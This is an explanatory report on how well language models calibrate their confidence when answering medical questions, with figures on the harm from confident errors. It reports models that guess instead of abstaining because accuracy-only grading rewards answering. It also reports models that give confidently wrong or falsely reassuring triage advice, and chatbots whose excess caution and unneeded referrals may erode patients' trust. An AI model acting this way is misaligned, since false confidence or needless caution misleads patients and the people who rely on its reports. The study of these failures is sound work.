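| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
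| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better calibrated than two models that got more answers right. Boie and colleagues caution that each model may use the 0 to 100 scale differently, so the ranking could partly reflect how the models express confidence, though this makes little difference to a patient who reads the number.

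ECE varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, it ranged from 0.041 for questions about the skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Each figure is based on only 100 questions per model, so chance could account for much of the skin figure, but not for the preventive medicine figure. Boie and colleagues suggest that training data cover skin disease better, or that questions on preventive medicine have less clear-cut answers. They tested neither idea and did not control for how hard the questions were.

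Tahermazandarani and colleagues also counted wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence, the errors that matter most for safety. These made up 3.4% of GPT-5's answers, 18.0% of GPT-4o's and 49.8% of Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got half the questions wrong, and its confidence was close to 100% on every answer. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with 81% confidence and 83% accuracy.

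### Token probabilities and agreement compared

Bentegeac and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of models' stated confidence with their token probabilities, though the models are now old. In 2024 they gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nearly all the stated confidence scores were above 80 and multiples of five. Their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from about 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.7. The probability of the chosen letter did better in every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

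GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so about 110 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. A hospital that used the best cut-off for verbalized confidence would recheck about 384 of the 1,000 and miss 29 wrong answers. With the best cut-off for token probability, it would recheck about 283 and miss 14. Bentegeac and colleagues chose both cut-offs after seeing which answers were right, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results on new questions. In most models, token probabilities ranked the answers well but overstated how many were right.

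*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found the opposite for token probabilities after putting 1,810 questions from 11 specialties to ten open models. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, average token probability had an AUROC of only 0.66 and an ECE of 0.168, while semantic entropy, which measures agreement over ten runs, had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.051. The two studies probably disagree because they used different tokens. Bentegeac and colleagues took the probability of a single letter, whereas Testoni and Calixto had the models write full answers and averaged over all the words, most of which have no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. Patients get full answers, so the good result from 2024 may not help them.

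Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that takes less computation, for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They counted the words, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in those steps. A simple formula based on these counts had an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for a second model, from a single run. They fitted the formula to the marked answers to 40% of the questions, which gave it an advantage over the untrained signals. The method also requires access to the written steps.

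Han and colleagues tested newer commercial models, comparing two ways to measure confidence: asking the model how confident it is and checking how often its answers agree across repeated runs. They ran each of 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine's website 20 times. The table compares their AUROC values with those of the two studies above. The agreement column uses the share of matching runs for Han and colleagues and semantic entropy for Testoni and Calixto.

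| Study | Model | Asking | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | – |
| Testoni and Calixto | DeepSeek-R1-70B | – | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Han and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | – | 0.79 |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.72 | – | 0.74 |
| Han and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | – | 0.67 |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.60 | – | 0.58 |

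Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the ultrasound cases, answering about 74% correctly, but its verbalized confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. Agreement between repeated answers worked well for Gemini but badly for GPT-4o, which was almost as consistent but got fewer than half of its answers right. Multiplying agreement by verbalized confidence gave the best score for three of the four models, reaching 0.83 for Gemini. With only 94 cases, each score could be off by about 0.1, so the ranking of methods within each model is uncertain, but the gap between agreement and verbalized confidence for Gemini is too large to be explained by this error.

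*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, a November 2026 paper on two open-weight models, found that the models were strongly overconfident on exam questions in both languages. Adjusting a single number removed most of the calibration error. But withholding the least certain answers raised accuracy substantially only for the most accurate model, because the confidence scores of the others did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

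### Scans and X-rays

Models that read medical images are worse calibrated than those that answer written exams. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions about radiology images and measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed over 20 runs. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, got 65% right with an average confidence of 95%. The models must have repeated the same wrong readings across runs, and checking for agreement cannot detect such errors. The confidence that models stated in words was generally even less well calibrated, and telling them to reason step by step or to consider a penalty for errors did not reliably help.

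The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested the most recent models. The first version of its test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), compared AI models with four radiologists and four trainees on a small set of difficult cases. The radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro got 51% right, ahead of the trainees' 45%.

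The second version, RadLE 2.0, also tests confidence. It tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

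These points mix accuracy with calibration. The maximum works out at ten points a case, so a model that was fully confident every time would score about 760 with 138 cases right and 62 wrong, even if it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing the models is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, yet it scored below Claude Fable 5 once confidence counted. Much of its shortfall against the radiologists must therefore come from high confidence in wrong answers. The lab said that several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less, and that open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. The Decoder's account is a summary, and the lab had not yet published its full paper when the account appeared.

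### Why confidence runs high

Most explanations of overconfidence begin with how companies train their models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer has people or another model choose the better of two answers, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the raters favour firm answers over hesitant ones, this preference training rewards firmness even when the facts don't justify it. Tang and Chen, citing two papers from 2024, write that such training raises accuracy but inflates confidence.

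The best way to test this is to measure one model's calibration before and after preference training. The medical studies above tested only finished models, so their evidence is indirect, and it is mixed. In one of the tests by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 66%. That is what one would expect if training had changed how confident the model sounds more than it changed the underlying probabilities. But GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, slightly below the 88% average of its token probabilities. GPT-5's slight underconfidence on exam questions also suggests that preference training, which commercial chatbots normally go through, does not have to leave a model overconfident.

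The training text may also contribute. Bentegeac and colleagues note that people often use numbers to exaggerate, as in "100% sure", and that the models' preference for multiples of five resembles a human habit. Testoni and Calixto think further training on medical text is the likely reason the biomedical models in their study often appeared overconfident. These explanations are plausible, but the studies did not test them directly.

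A second explanation concerns grading. Most exams and benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth zero, so a developer who wants a high score has every reason to train a model that always answers. A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the probability p of being right satisfies

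$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, as a fully confident one does in RadLE 2.0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses four points, the chance must be above 80%. The Decoder credits a highly cited paper with the argument that accuracy-only benchmarks train models to guess. The RadLE results fit this argument, since many models guessed when not answering would have scored better, but they do not prove it, because a model might guess for other reasons.

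Grading of this kind explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it is overconfident, because an ordinary exam would neither reward nor punish a model that guessed and wrote "30% confident". In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in each of their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. Yet GPT-5 was less sure of its guesses, so wrong answers given with high confidence made up 19% of its answers, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 was therefore the less dangerous of the two, even though it guessed more often. If that pattern holds elsewhere, better grading could stop the guessing but leave some of the false confidence.

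That experiment is weaker evidence about missing clinical information than the researchers suggest. They removed only the right answer and left each patient's description complete. A model that recognised the disease would find no correct option, and choosing the nearest alternative is a different mistake from diagnosing on too little evidence. In the first experiment, the researchers added warnings that details might be missing, and they count it as a failure that confidence barely changed. But no details were missing, so ignoring the warnings was arguably correct.

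### Whether newer and larger models are better calibrated

On exam questions, a company's newer and larger models are usually better calibrated than its older and smaller ones. Boie and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.127 for GPT-4o to 0.063 for GPT-5, and that GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions. Bentegeac and colleagues also found in 2024 that larger models were better calibrated.

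Some of that improvement may not be real, because uniformly high confidence gives a low ECE whenever accuracy is also high. If every new version of a model reports 92% confidence in every answer, ECE falls as accuracy approaches 92%, but the model will look overconfident again on harder questions. GPT-5's improvement seems to be partly real, because its average confidence fell to 69% when the right answer was missing, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86%.

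Larger models have no such advantage on images. Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between smaller and larger versions of the same models, and the larger version was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. Among the open models that Testoni and Calixto tested on text, the smallest, with three billion parameters, was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones but among the worst calibrated. The most accurate model was not always the best calibrated. On children's medicine, DeepSeek-R1-70B got 89% right and Llama-3.1-70B 85%, but Llama was better calibrated.

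Calibration on general knowledge also varies widely among current models, so age alone cannot explain the differences. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and, like Boie and colleagues, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103) and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst (0.367), and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser would.

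*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from Cortico Health Technologies, a company that builds clinical software, measures how often models miss serious conditions. Two models from late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, failed to flag any serious condition in about 2% of the serious cases, all of which were synthetic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, failed in 49%. The models also gave a probability for each diagnosis they listed, but the safety score ignores those probabilities, so it doesn't measure how confident the models were when they missed a serious condition.

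### Exam questions and real patients

An exam question contains all the facts a candidate needs and has one right answer, usually listed among four or five options. A message from a patient has none of these features. Exams are still useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions and nobody disputes the marking. A model that is badly overconfident on an exam is unlikely to do better with a patient's vague description of chest pain, but good calibration on an exam is much weaker evidence of good calibration with patients.

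Byun and colleagues found that models were more overconfident on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. For mid-sized models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of verbalized confidence was 0.42 on open-ended questions and 0.24 on multiple-choice ones.

Ren and colleagues tested models in conditions closer to a real consultation. They revealed 583 cases, two-thirds of them written as doctor-patient conversations, in six stages, from a single exchange or sentence to the whole record, and asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis at each stage. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information. When GPT-4.1 was asked how sure it was, its stated confidence tracked its accuracy very closely, with correlations of 0.98 or more. This is encouraging but weak evidence of good calibration, because each correlation is based on only six averages, and a model whose confidence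 rose from 85% to 90% while its accuracy rose from 20% to 60% would also score close to 1.

Across the 27 methods of measuring confidence in the same study, asking the model how confident it was best separated right diagnoses from wrong ones in the conversations, while agreement worked best on cases from licensing exams. A hospital that chose its method from exam results could therefore choose the wrong one for its patients.

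*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on questions patients might ask after reading a scan report. The researchers generated 2,000 questions from 200 real reports, and the models rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 10. The answers were accurate 98% of the time when explaining medical terms, but only 82% of the time when the question was how certain the diagnosis was. Of the 131 answers that contained clinically significant misinformation, most had a confidence rating of 8 or more: 62% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94% from GPT-4o mini and all of those from Grok. Grok was also the most accurate model, with 95% of its answers fully correct. A patient would usually have been right to trust its high ratings, but those ratings would have given no warning of its serious errors.

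## How a confident error can lead to a death

A badly calibrated answer harms a patient only if it changes what someone does. This happens when the error moves the estimated probability of an illness across the threshold for acting rather than waiting, which is often very low for dangerous illnesses.

### How small a risk justifies acting

Suppose someone with chest pain can either go to hospital now or wait, and p is the probability that they have a dangerous illness. If they go and are well, they suffer a harm C, such as the cost, a lost day and perhaps an unnecessary scan. If they wait and are ill, they suffer a harm H, which is how much worse off they are than if they had gone at once. The expected harm of going is (1 − p)C and the expected harm of waiting is pH, so going is better when

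$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless trip, H is 50C and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Someone with a 3% risk should go, even though there is a 97% chance that nothing dangerous is wrong.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived this rule for doctors who must decide on a treatment without further tests. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues warn that the rule fails if the probability p and the harm H overlap. If "dangerous illness" is defined as a clot that will kill without treatment, p already includes the chance of death, and including it in H as well counts it twice. They also add a term for the patient's values, since two people with the same risk may reasonably choose differently.

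Thresholds this low exist in medicine. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, cites a calculation by the same method which found that testing for a clot in the lung is worthwhile only if the probability of one is above 1.8%. Below that, doctors should not order even the first blood test, because a positive result would lead to a scan that does more harm than good on average.

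If 10,000 patients each have a 5% risk of an emergency and a model treats the risk as 1%, which is below the 2% threshold, it tells them all to wait, including the 500 who have the emergency. The model is in effect 99% confident that nothing dangerous is wrong and is right 95% of the time, so the calibration gap is only four points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be lower than that of any of the six models that Boie and colleagues tested on exam questions.

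Sending everyone to hospital would have cost 9,500C in needless trips. Telling everyone to wait costs 500 × 50C, or 25,000C, which is 15,500C more. If waiting raises each of the 500 ill patients' chance of dying by four percentage points, the advice causes 20 deaths. The four-point increase is invented, so the 20 deaths are an illustration, not an estimate. The figure also assumes that everyone follows the advice and nobody steps in.

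Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a general formula for this cost. When miscalibration changes the decision, the extra harm per patient is

$$(C+H)\times\left|\,\text{true rate} - \text{threshold}\,\right|$$

and otherwise it is zero. Here it comes to 51C × (5% − 1.96%), or 1.55C per patient, which matches the total above. The model's stated probability does not appear in the formula, because it matters only which side of the threshold it falls on. A model that said 0.1% would do exactly as much damage as one that said 1%. A model that said 11% when the truth was 15% would also be four points off, but it would do no damage at all.

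The advice to wait is wrong if a missed case is between 19 and 99 times as bad as a needless trip. If it is less than 19 times as bad, waiting is the right choice for someone with a 5% risk. If it is more than 99 times as bad, even an estimate of 1% is reason enough to go.

A developer can test for this failure without knowing any individual's true risk. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that withholding care from a group is justified only if the share who turn out to be ill is below the threshold. In the example, that share is 5%, which is above the threshold, so the patients would have done better if the model had sent everyone to hospital without assessing them. To run the test, the developer has to follow up the people who were told to wait, and a chatbot company may never learn what happened to them.

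Chatbots rarely state how likely an emergency is or how likely it must be to justify seeking emergency care, and a reply can be wrong about either. In one of the asthma cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, the model described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then advised against going to the emergency department, partly because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Requiring proof sets the threshold far too high, because a risk of a few per cent is enough to justify going.

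### The six conditions

In practice, most people who get bad advice survive it. For a confident error to end in a death, six things must all happen: the case is dangerous (D), the answer is wrong (W), it gives no signal of doubt (S), the person acts on it (A), nobody catches the mistake in time (N), and the harm becomes irreversible and fatal (F). The probability of the whole chain is a product in which each factor is conditional on everything before it:

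$$P(D)\,P(W|D)\,P(S|D,W)\,P(A|D,W,S)\,P(N|D,W,S,A)\,P(F|D,W,S,A,N)$$

The last factor should count only patients who would have survived with prompt care. The table follows a million people who ask a chatbot about symptoms. All of its probabilities are invented.

| Condition | Assumed probability | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous case | 1% | 10,000 |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 2,000 |
| No signal of doubt | 50% | 1,000 |
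| Person acts on it | 50% | 500 |
| No check in time | 50% | 250 |
| Fatal harm | 4% | 10 |

Ten deaths per million is a small rate, but it would mean many deaths among hundreds of millions of users. The estimate is also extremely uncertain. If each of the six probabilities could be as low as half or as high as double its assumed value, the rate could be anywhere from 0.16 to 640 deaths per million. Any single death rate quoted for chatbot advice depends on guesses about several of these probabilities.

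Researchers have measured some factors much better than others. OpenAI's usage counts do not separate emergencies from questions about diet, so it is unclear how many questions come from people in real danger. Many studies have measured wrong answers, mostly in written test cases.

A few studies measure wrong answers and confidence together. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 open-weight models 200 written radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay. Without reference material, the models chose such an option in 12.0% of answers. About two-thirds of these errors (8.0% of all answers) were made with high confidence, meaning that the answer stayed nearly the same over repeated runs. A user who asks only once cannot see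 this consistency, so the figure is only a rough guide to how sure a reply would have sounded.

Newer models are also overconfident. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a benchmark study, found that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave its answer a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the answer was right only 41.1% of the time.

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), users followed the direction of a chatbot's recommendation whether or not it was accurate. Much less is known about later checks of such advice. Many participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) verified a model's answers even when they saw no uncertainty information, though some trusted the model outright. People in an experiment have time to verify answers, but someone with a failing heart may not. Clinical studies measure how delay affects survival, but only in patients who reached a hospital.

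Multiplying figures from these separate studies would be a mistake even if each figure were correct. The formula works even when the factors are related, but each one must be measured among people who have already met the earlier conditions. Suppose half of all emergencies are obvious and half are vague. The model is never wrong about the obvious ones, and 20% of those patients would have no later check. It is wrong about 60% of the vague ones, and 80% of those patients would have no check. Across all emergencies, the model is wrong in 30% and there is no later check in 50%, which multiply to 15%. The true share with both a wrong answer and no check is 24%.

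The factors probably do rise together. A relative who says "it's nothing" may both sway the chatbot and persuade the patient to stay at home. Vague symptoms can mislead the model, the patient and a nurse on the telephone at once. The model's confidence also may not fall when its answers get worse. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was usually right and slightly underconfident, but when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it got four of nine cases right with an average confidence of 73%. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

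Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the study by Wind and colleagues, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a dangerous answer on each of the 15 riskiest questions. Some symptoms can make patients less likely to follow bad advice. For example, a person in severe pain may call an ambulance whatever the chatbot advises.

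### Delayed care, drug errors and missed tests

The most direct way a confident error can lead to a death is by delaying treatment. In a type A aortic dissection, the inner wall of the body's main artery tears close to the heart, and the usual treatment is emergency surgery. *Early Mortality in Type A Acute Aortic Dissection* (2022) covers 5,611 patients in an international registry. Within 48 hours of reaching hospital, 4.4% of the patients whom doctors planned to operate on had died, compared with 23.7% of those whom doctors planned to treat without surgery. The second figure is equivalent to about one death per 200 patients every hour.

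That difference is only a rough measure of the harm caused by delay. The patients without planned surgery were ten years older on average, and many had other serious illnesses, so some would have died anyway. But they were receiving hospital care, whereas someone who follows advice to rest at home gets no treatment. ChatGPT Health recognised aortic dissection every time in a supplementary test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, so the illnesses a model misses are not necessarily the deadliest.

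Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Doctors try to give antibiotics quickly, but the evidence that this prevents deaths is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied 15,317 patients at one hospital in Taiwan. In-hospital mortality was 35.9% among patients who got antibiotics within an hour and 50.9% among those who waited more than three hours. Patients treated in the first hour had a raw death rate about a quarter lower than those treated later, but the patients who waited longer were also sicker. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the hazard of death was only about 6% lower with treatment in the first hour.

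The harm from delay may not increase steadily either. In *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a study of children with sepsis, the odds of death rose only after a delay of 330 minutes. *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy* describes the link between timing and mortality as controversial. These studies also measure delay from arrival in hospital or later. A chatbot that recommends seeing a doctor in a day or two adds delay before that point, and the studies provide little evidence about delays of that length.

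A reassuring answer from a chatbot causes a death only if the patient would have sought care sooner without it. Diagnosis can be slow even when no chatbot is involved. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic delay in pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues, 2022) found that a clot in the lung was diagnosed an average of 6.3 days after the first symptoms.

When a model makes an error about drugs, it often recommends something harmful. A wrong dose of a prescription medicine usually has to get past a pharmacist or a nurse, but patients can stop taking a drug on their own. They can therefore act on a confident "you can safely stop taking it" without the check that most other treatment decisions have. *Nonadherence to antiepileptic drugs and increased mortality* (Faught, Duh and colleagues, 2008) examined insurance claims for 33,658 Americans with epilepsy.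 The risk of death was 3.32 times as high in quarters when patients had too few pills to cover at least 80% of the days. People who miss their medicine may differ in other ways that raise their risk, such as money trouble, and the study did not look at why they stopped. It does show that the risk of death can be high when patients miss a drug whose benefit they may not notice from day to day.

Errors of omission, such as a missing test or referral, usually cause harm more slowly. If a chatbot attributes blood in the stool to haemorrhoids and never mentions a bowel examination, a cancer may go unnoticed for months. The patient has many chances to see a doctor in that time, but each reassuring answer makes a visit seem less necessary. Confidence scores are also least useful for these errors, because a model's 95% confidence in everything it wrote about haemorrhoids does not cover the test it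 left out. By the time someone finds the cancer, it is very hard to tell whether the earlier advice changed the outcome.

### Harm from too little confidence

Reversing the worked example shows the harm from underconfidence. The 10,000 patients now have a 1% risk, but the model treats it as 5% and sends them all to hospital. This finds 100 emergencies and causes 9,900 needless trips. Waiting would have caused 5,000C of harm, so the excess harm is 4,900C, about a third of the excess from the opposite error. But many more people have a 1% risk than a 5% risk. If underconfidence affects a little over three times as many people, it does as much harm in total. Some of that harm can be fatal, because a crowded emergency department takes longer to reach a patient who is having a heart attack.

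The same model can recommend too little care in some cases and too much in others. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies and also recommended too much care in 65% of its responses to nonurgent cases, usually an unneeded doctor's appointment. Making every answer more cautious would reduce under-triage but lead to more unneeded care.

People also learn to ignore warnings when they see too many. Hospital software that warns of drug interactions is an older example. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. One medical centre's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which reviewers later judged 92% clinically insignificant. Overriding most of them was reasonable, but about four per admission mattered, and they looked much like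 the rest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss true warnings. If a chatbot ends every answer with "see a doctor", patients may well learn to ignore that advice too.

Underconfidence can also make people reject good advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. The task was very different from medical work, but in this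 study underconfidence reduced the benefit of the AI's help at least as much as overconfidence did.

The evidence from medicine is less direct. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial in which randomly chosen patients given access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of the trial's effects to defensive guardrails in the model's training, though the trial does not establish that excessive caution caused the patients' reluctance. A chatbot that leaves patients less willing to follow their doctor's advice could still do harm, even if its own answers are safe.

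### Whether accuracy or calibration is at fault

Accuracy alone is a poor guide for developers trying to prevent these deaths, unless the model is never wrong and so needs no calibration. Among the 10,000 patients with a 5% risk, "you're fine, wait" is correct for 9,500 and "this is an emergency" is correct for only 500. A developer who counted only right answers would therefore keep the advice to wait, even though it causes the deaths.

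Correcting the estimate from 1% to 5% would change the advice for all 10,000 patients, although the model would be no better at telling who is ill. This would remove 15,500C of the 25,000C of harm. The remaining 9,500C comes from needless trips, and reducing it would require a model that is better at telling who is ill, or a test that supplies the missing information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also divide avoidable harm into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that requires a better model.

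A perfectly calibrated model can still miss emergencies. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 patients a 1% risk of an emergency, and 100 of them have one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it failed to recognise that 100 of the patients described a combination of symptoms that carries a 50% risk. About 50 people with an emergency stay at home as a result, and recalibration cannot help them because 1% is already the correct average for the whole group. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) confirms this in experiments where recalibration removed nearly all of the miscalibration but could not restore information that the scores had lost.

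A truthful "I am not sure" can therefore save a patient only if the model has some sign that the case is doubtful. In the asthma case it had such a sign, because its reply mentioned the raised carbon dioxide. An honest statement that respiratory failure was possible should have led to advice to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the model on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In some replies the model identified the condition correctly but called it mild and advised care within a day or two. Doubt about the diagnosis would not have helped there, because the diagnosis was right and the mistake was about urgency.

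The doubt must also reach someone who can act on it while treatment still works. A patient with no way to get to a hospital gains little from an honest answer, and neither does one who asks too late. Even for patients who can get care in time, tentative wording alone may not be enough. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on chatbot medical advice, participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was firm or tentative, and disclaimers made them only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion. "I can't rule out something serious, so go to the emergency department now" is more likely to work than "I am not sure", because the patient does not have to work out what the doubt means for them.

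## How often the advice could cause severe harm

Testing dangerous advice on patients would be unethical, so researchers give a model written cases, have physicians decide what good advice would be, and count the answers that could seriously harm someone who followed them. The rates range from under 3% to over 50%, partly because researchers choose different cases, ask for answers in different forms, and count different things as errors.

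### Specialist questions in the NOHARM benchmark

NOHARM, the safety benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version contains 100 of these cases, ten from each of ten specialties, with minor details altered to protect patients' identities. For each case, specialists also picked ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether irrelevant details affect a model's advice.

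To build the marking scheme, the researchers had eight language models propose actions a doctor might take in each case, both sensible and harmful. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 an action that is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave a 9 to an action that was left out or a 1 to an action that was carried out.

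In one published example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, with blue skin and unstable blood pressure. Her next dose was two weeks away and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer mentioned the high risk of a worse reaction but still recommended giving the dose, with preventive medicines and a slower infusion.

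The share of cases in which the advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four clinical retrieval tools. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the changes were medically irrelevant. Errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omissions are hard for a reader to catch because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

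These rates depend on the marking rules. Language models marked the answers and counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. Both inflate the error rates, while the requirement that all three physicians agree lowers the rate of severe errors. The automatic marks agreed with physicians' marks about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, so inaccurate marking is probably not the main problem.

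Wu and colleagues state that their figures describe a selected set of cases and are not real-world event rates. A rate of 24.6% would mean that a quarter of patients were badly hurt only if doctors followed each plan exactly, added nothing, and every potential harm occurred. The cases also came from outpatients whose problems were puzzling but mostly not urgent, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies such as crushing chest pain. However, the researchers tested most systems through programming interfaces. Some products scored lower when the researchers tested them by hand, as a doctor would use them, although those tests took place on different dates.

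### Compared with doing nothing

A harm rate is hard to judge without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Wu and colleagues therefore scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. It could cause severe harm in 37% of cases by leaving out an important action. The worst system they tested had about two-thirds of that rate, and the best had about one-thirteenth.

This comparison is most relevant where patients face long waits for a specialist and get little care while they wait. Elsewhere it is an easy test to pass, because the doctor who asked the question would normally do something. Doctors can also cause harm, since generalist physicians in a randomized study on the same cases scored below many of the AI systems, even with AI help.

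NOHARM's scores show how often advice could cause severe harm. They don't account for confidence, so they don't show how often the answer gave the doctor a reason to check it.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

The best-known figure for missed emergencies comes from the study of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested the product within days of its launch in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and the other with test results and examination findings as well. Each of these 60 written cases, or vignettes, had 16 variants that changed the patient's race or sex, added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or mentioned an obstacle to getting care. That made 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

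- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct level from clinical guidelines. ChatGPT Health assigned level C instead of D in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%).

Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection), ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The researchers ran that test more than two weeks after the main one, so the underlying model may have changed in between.

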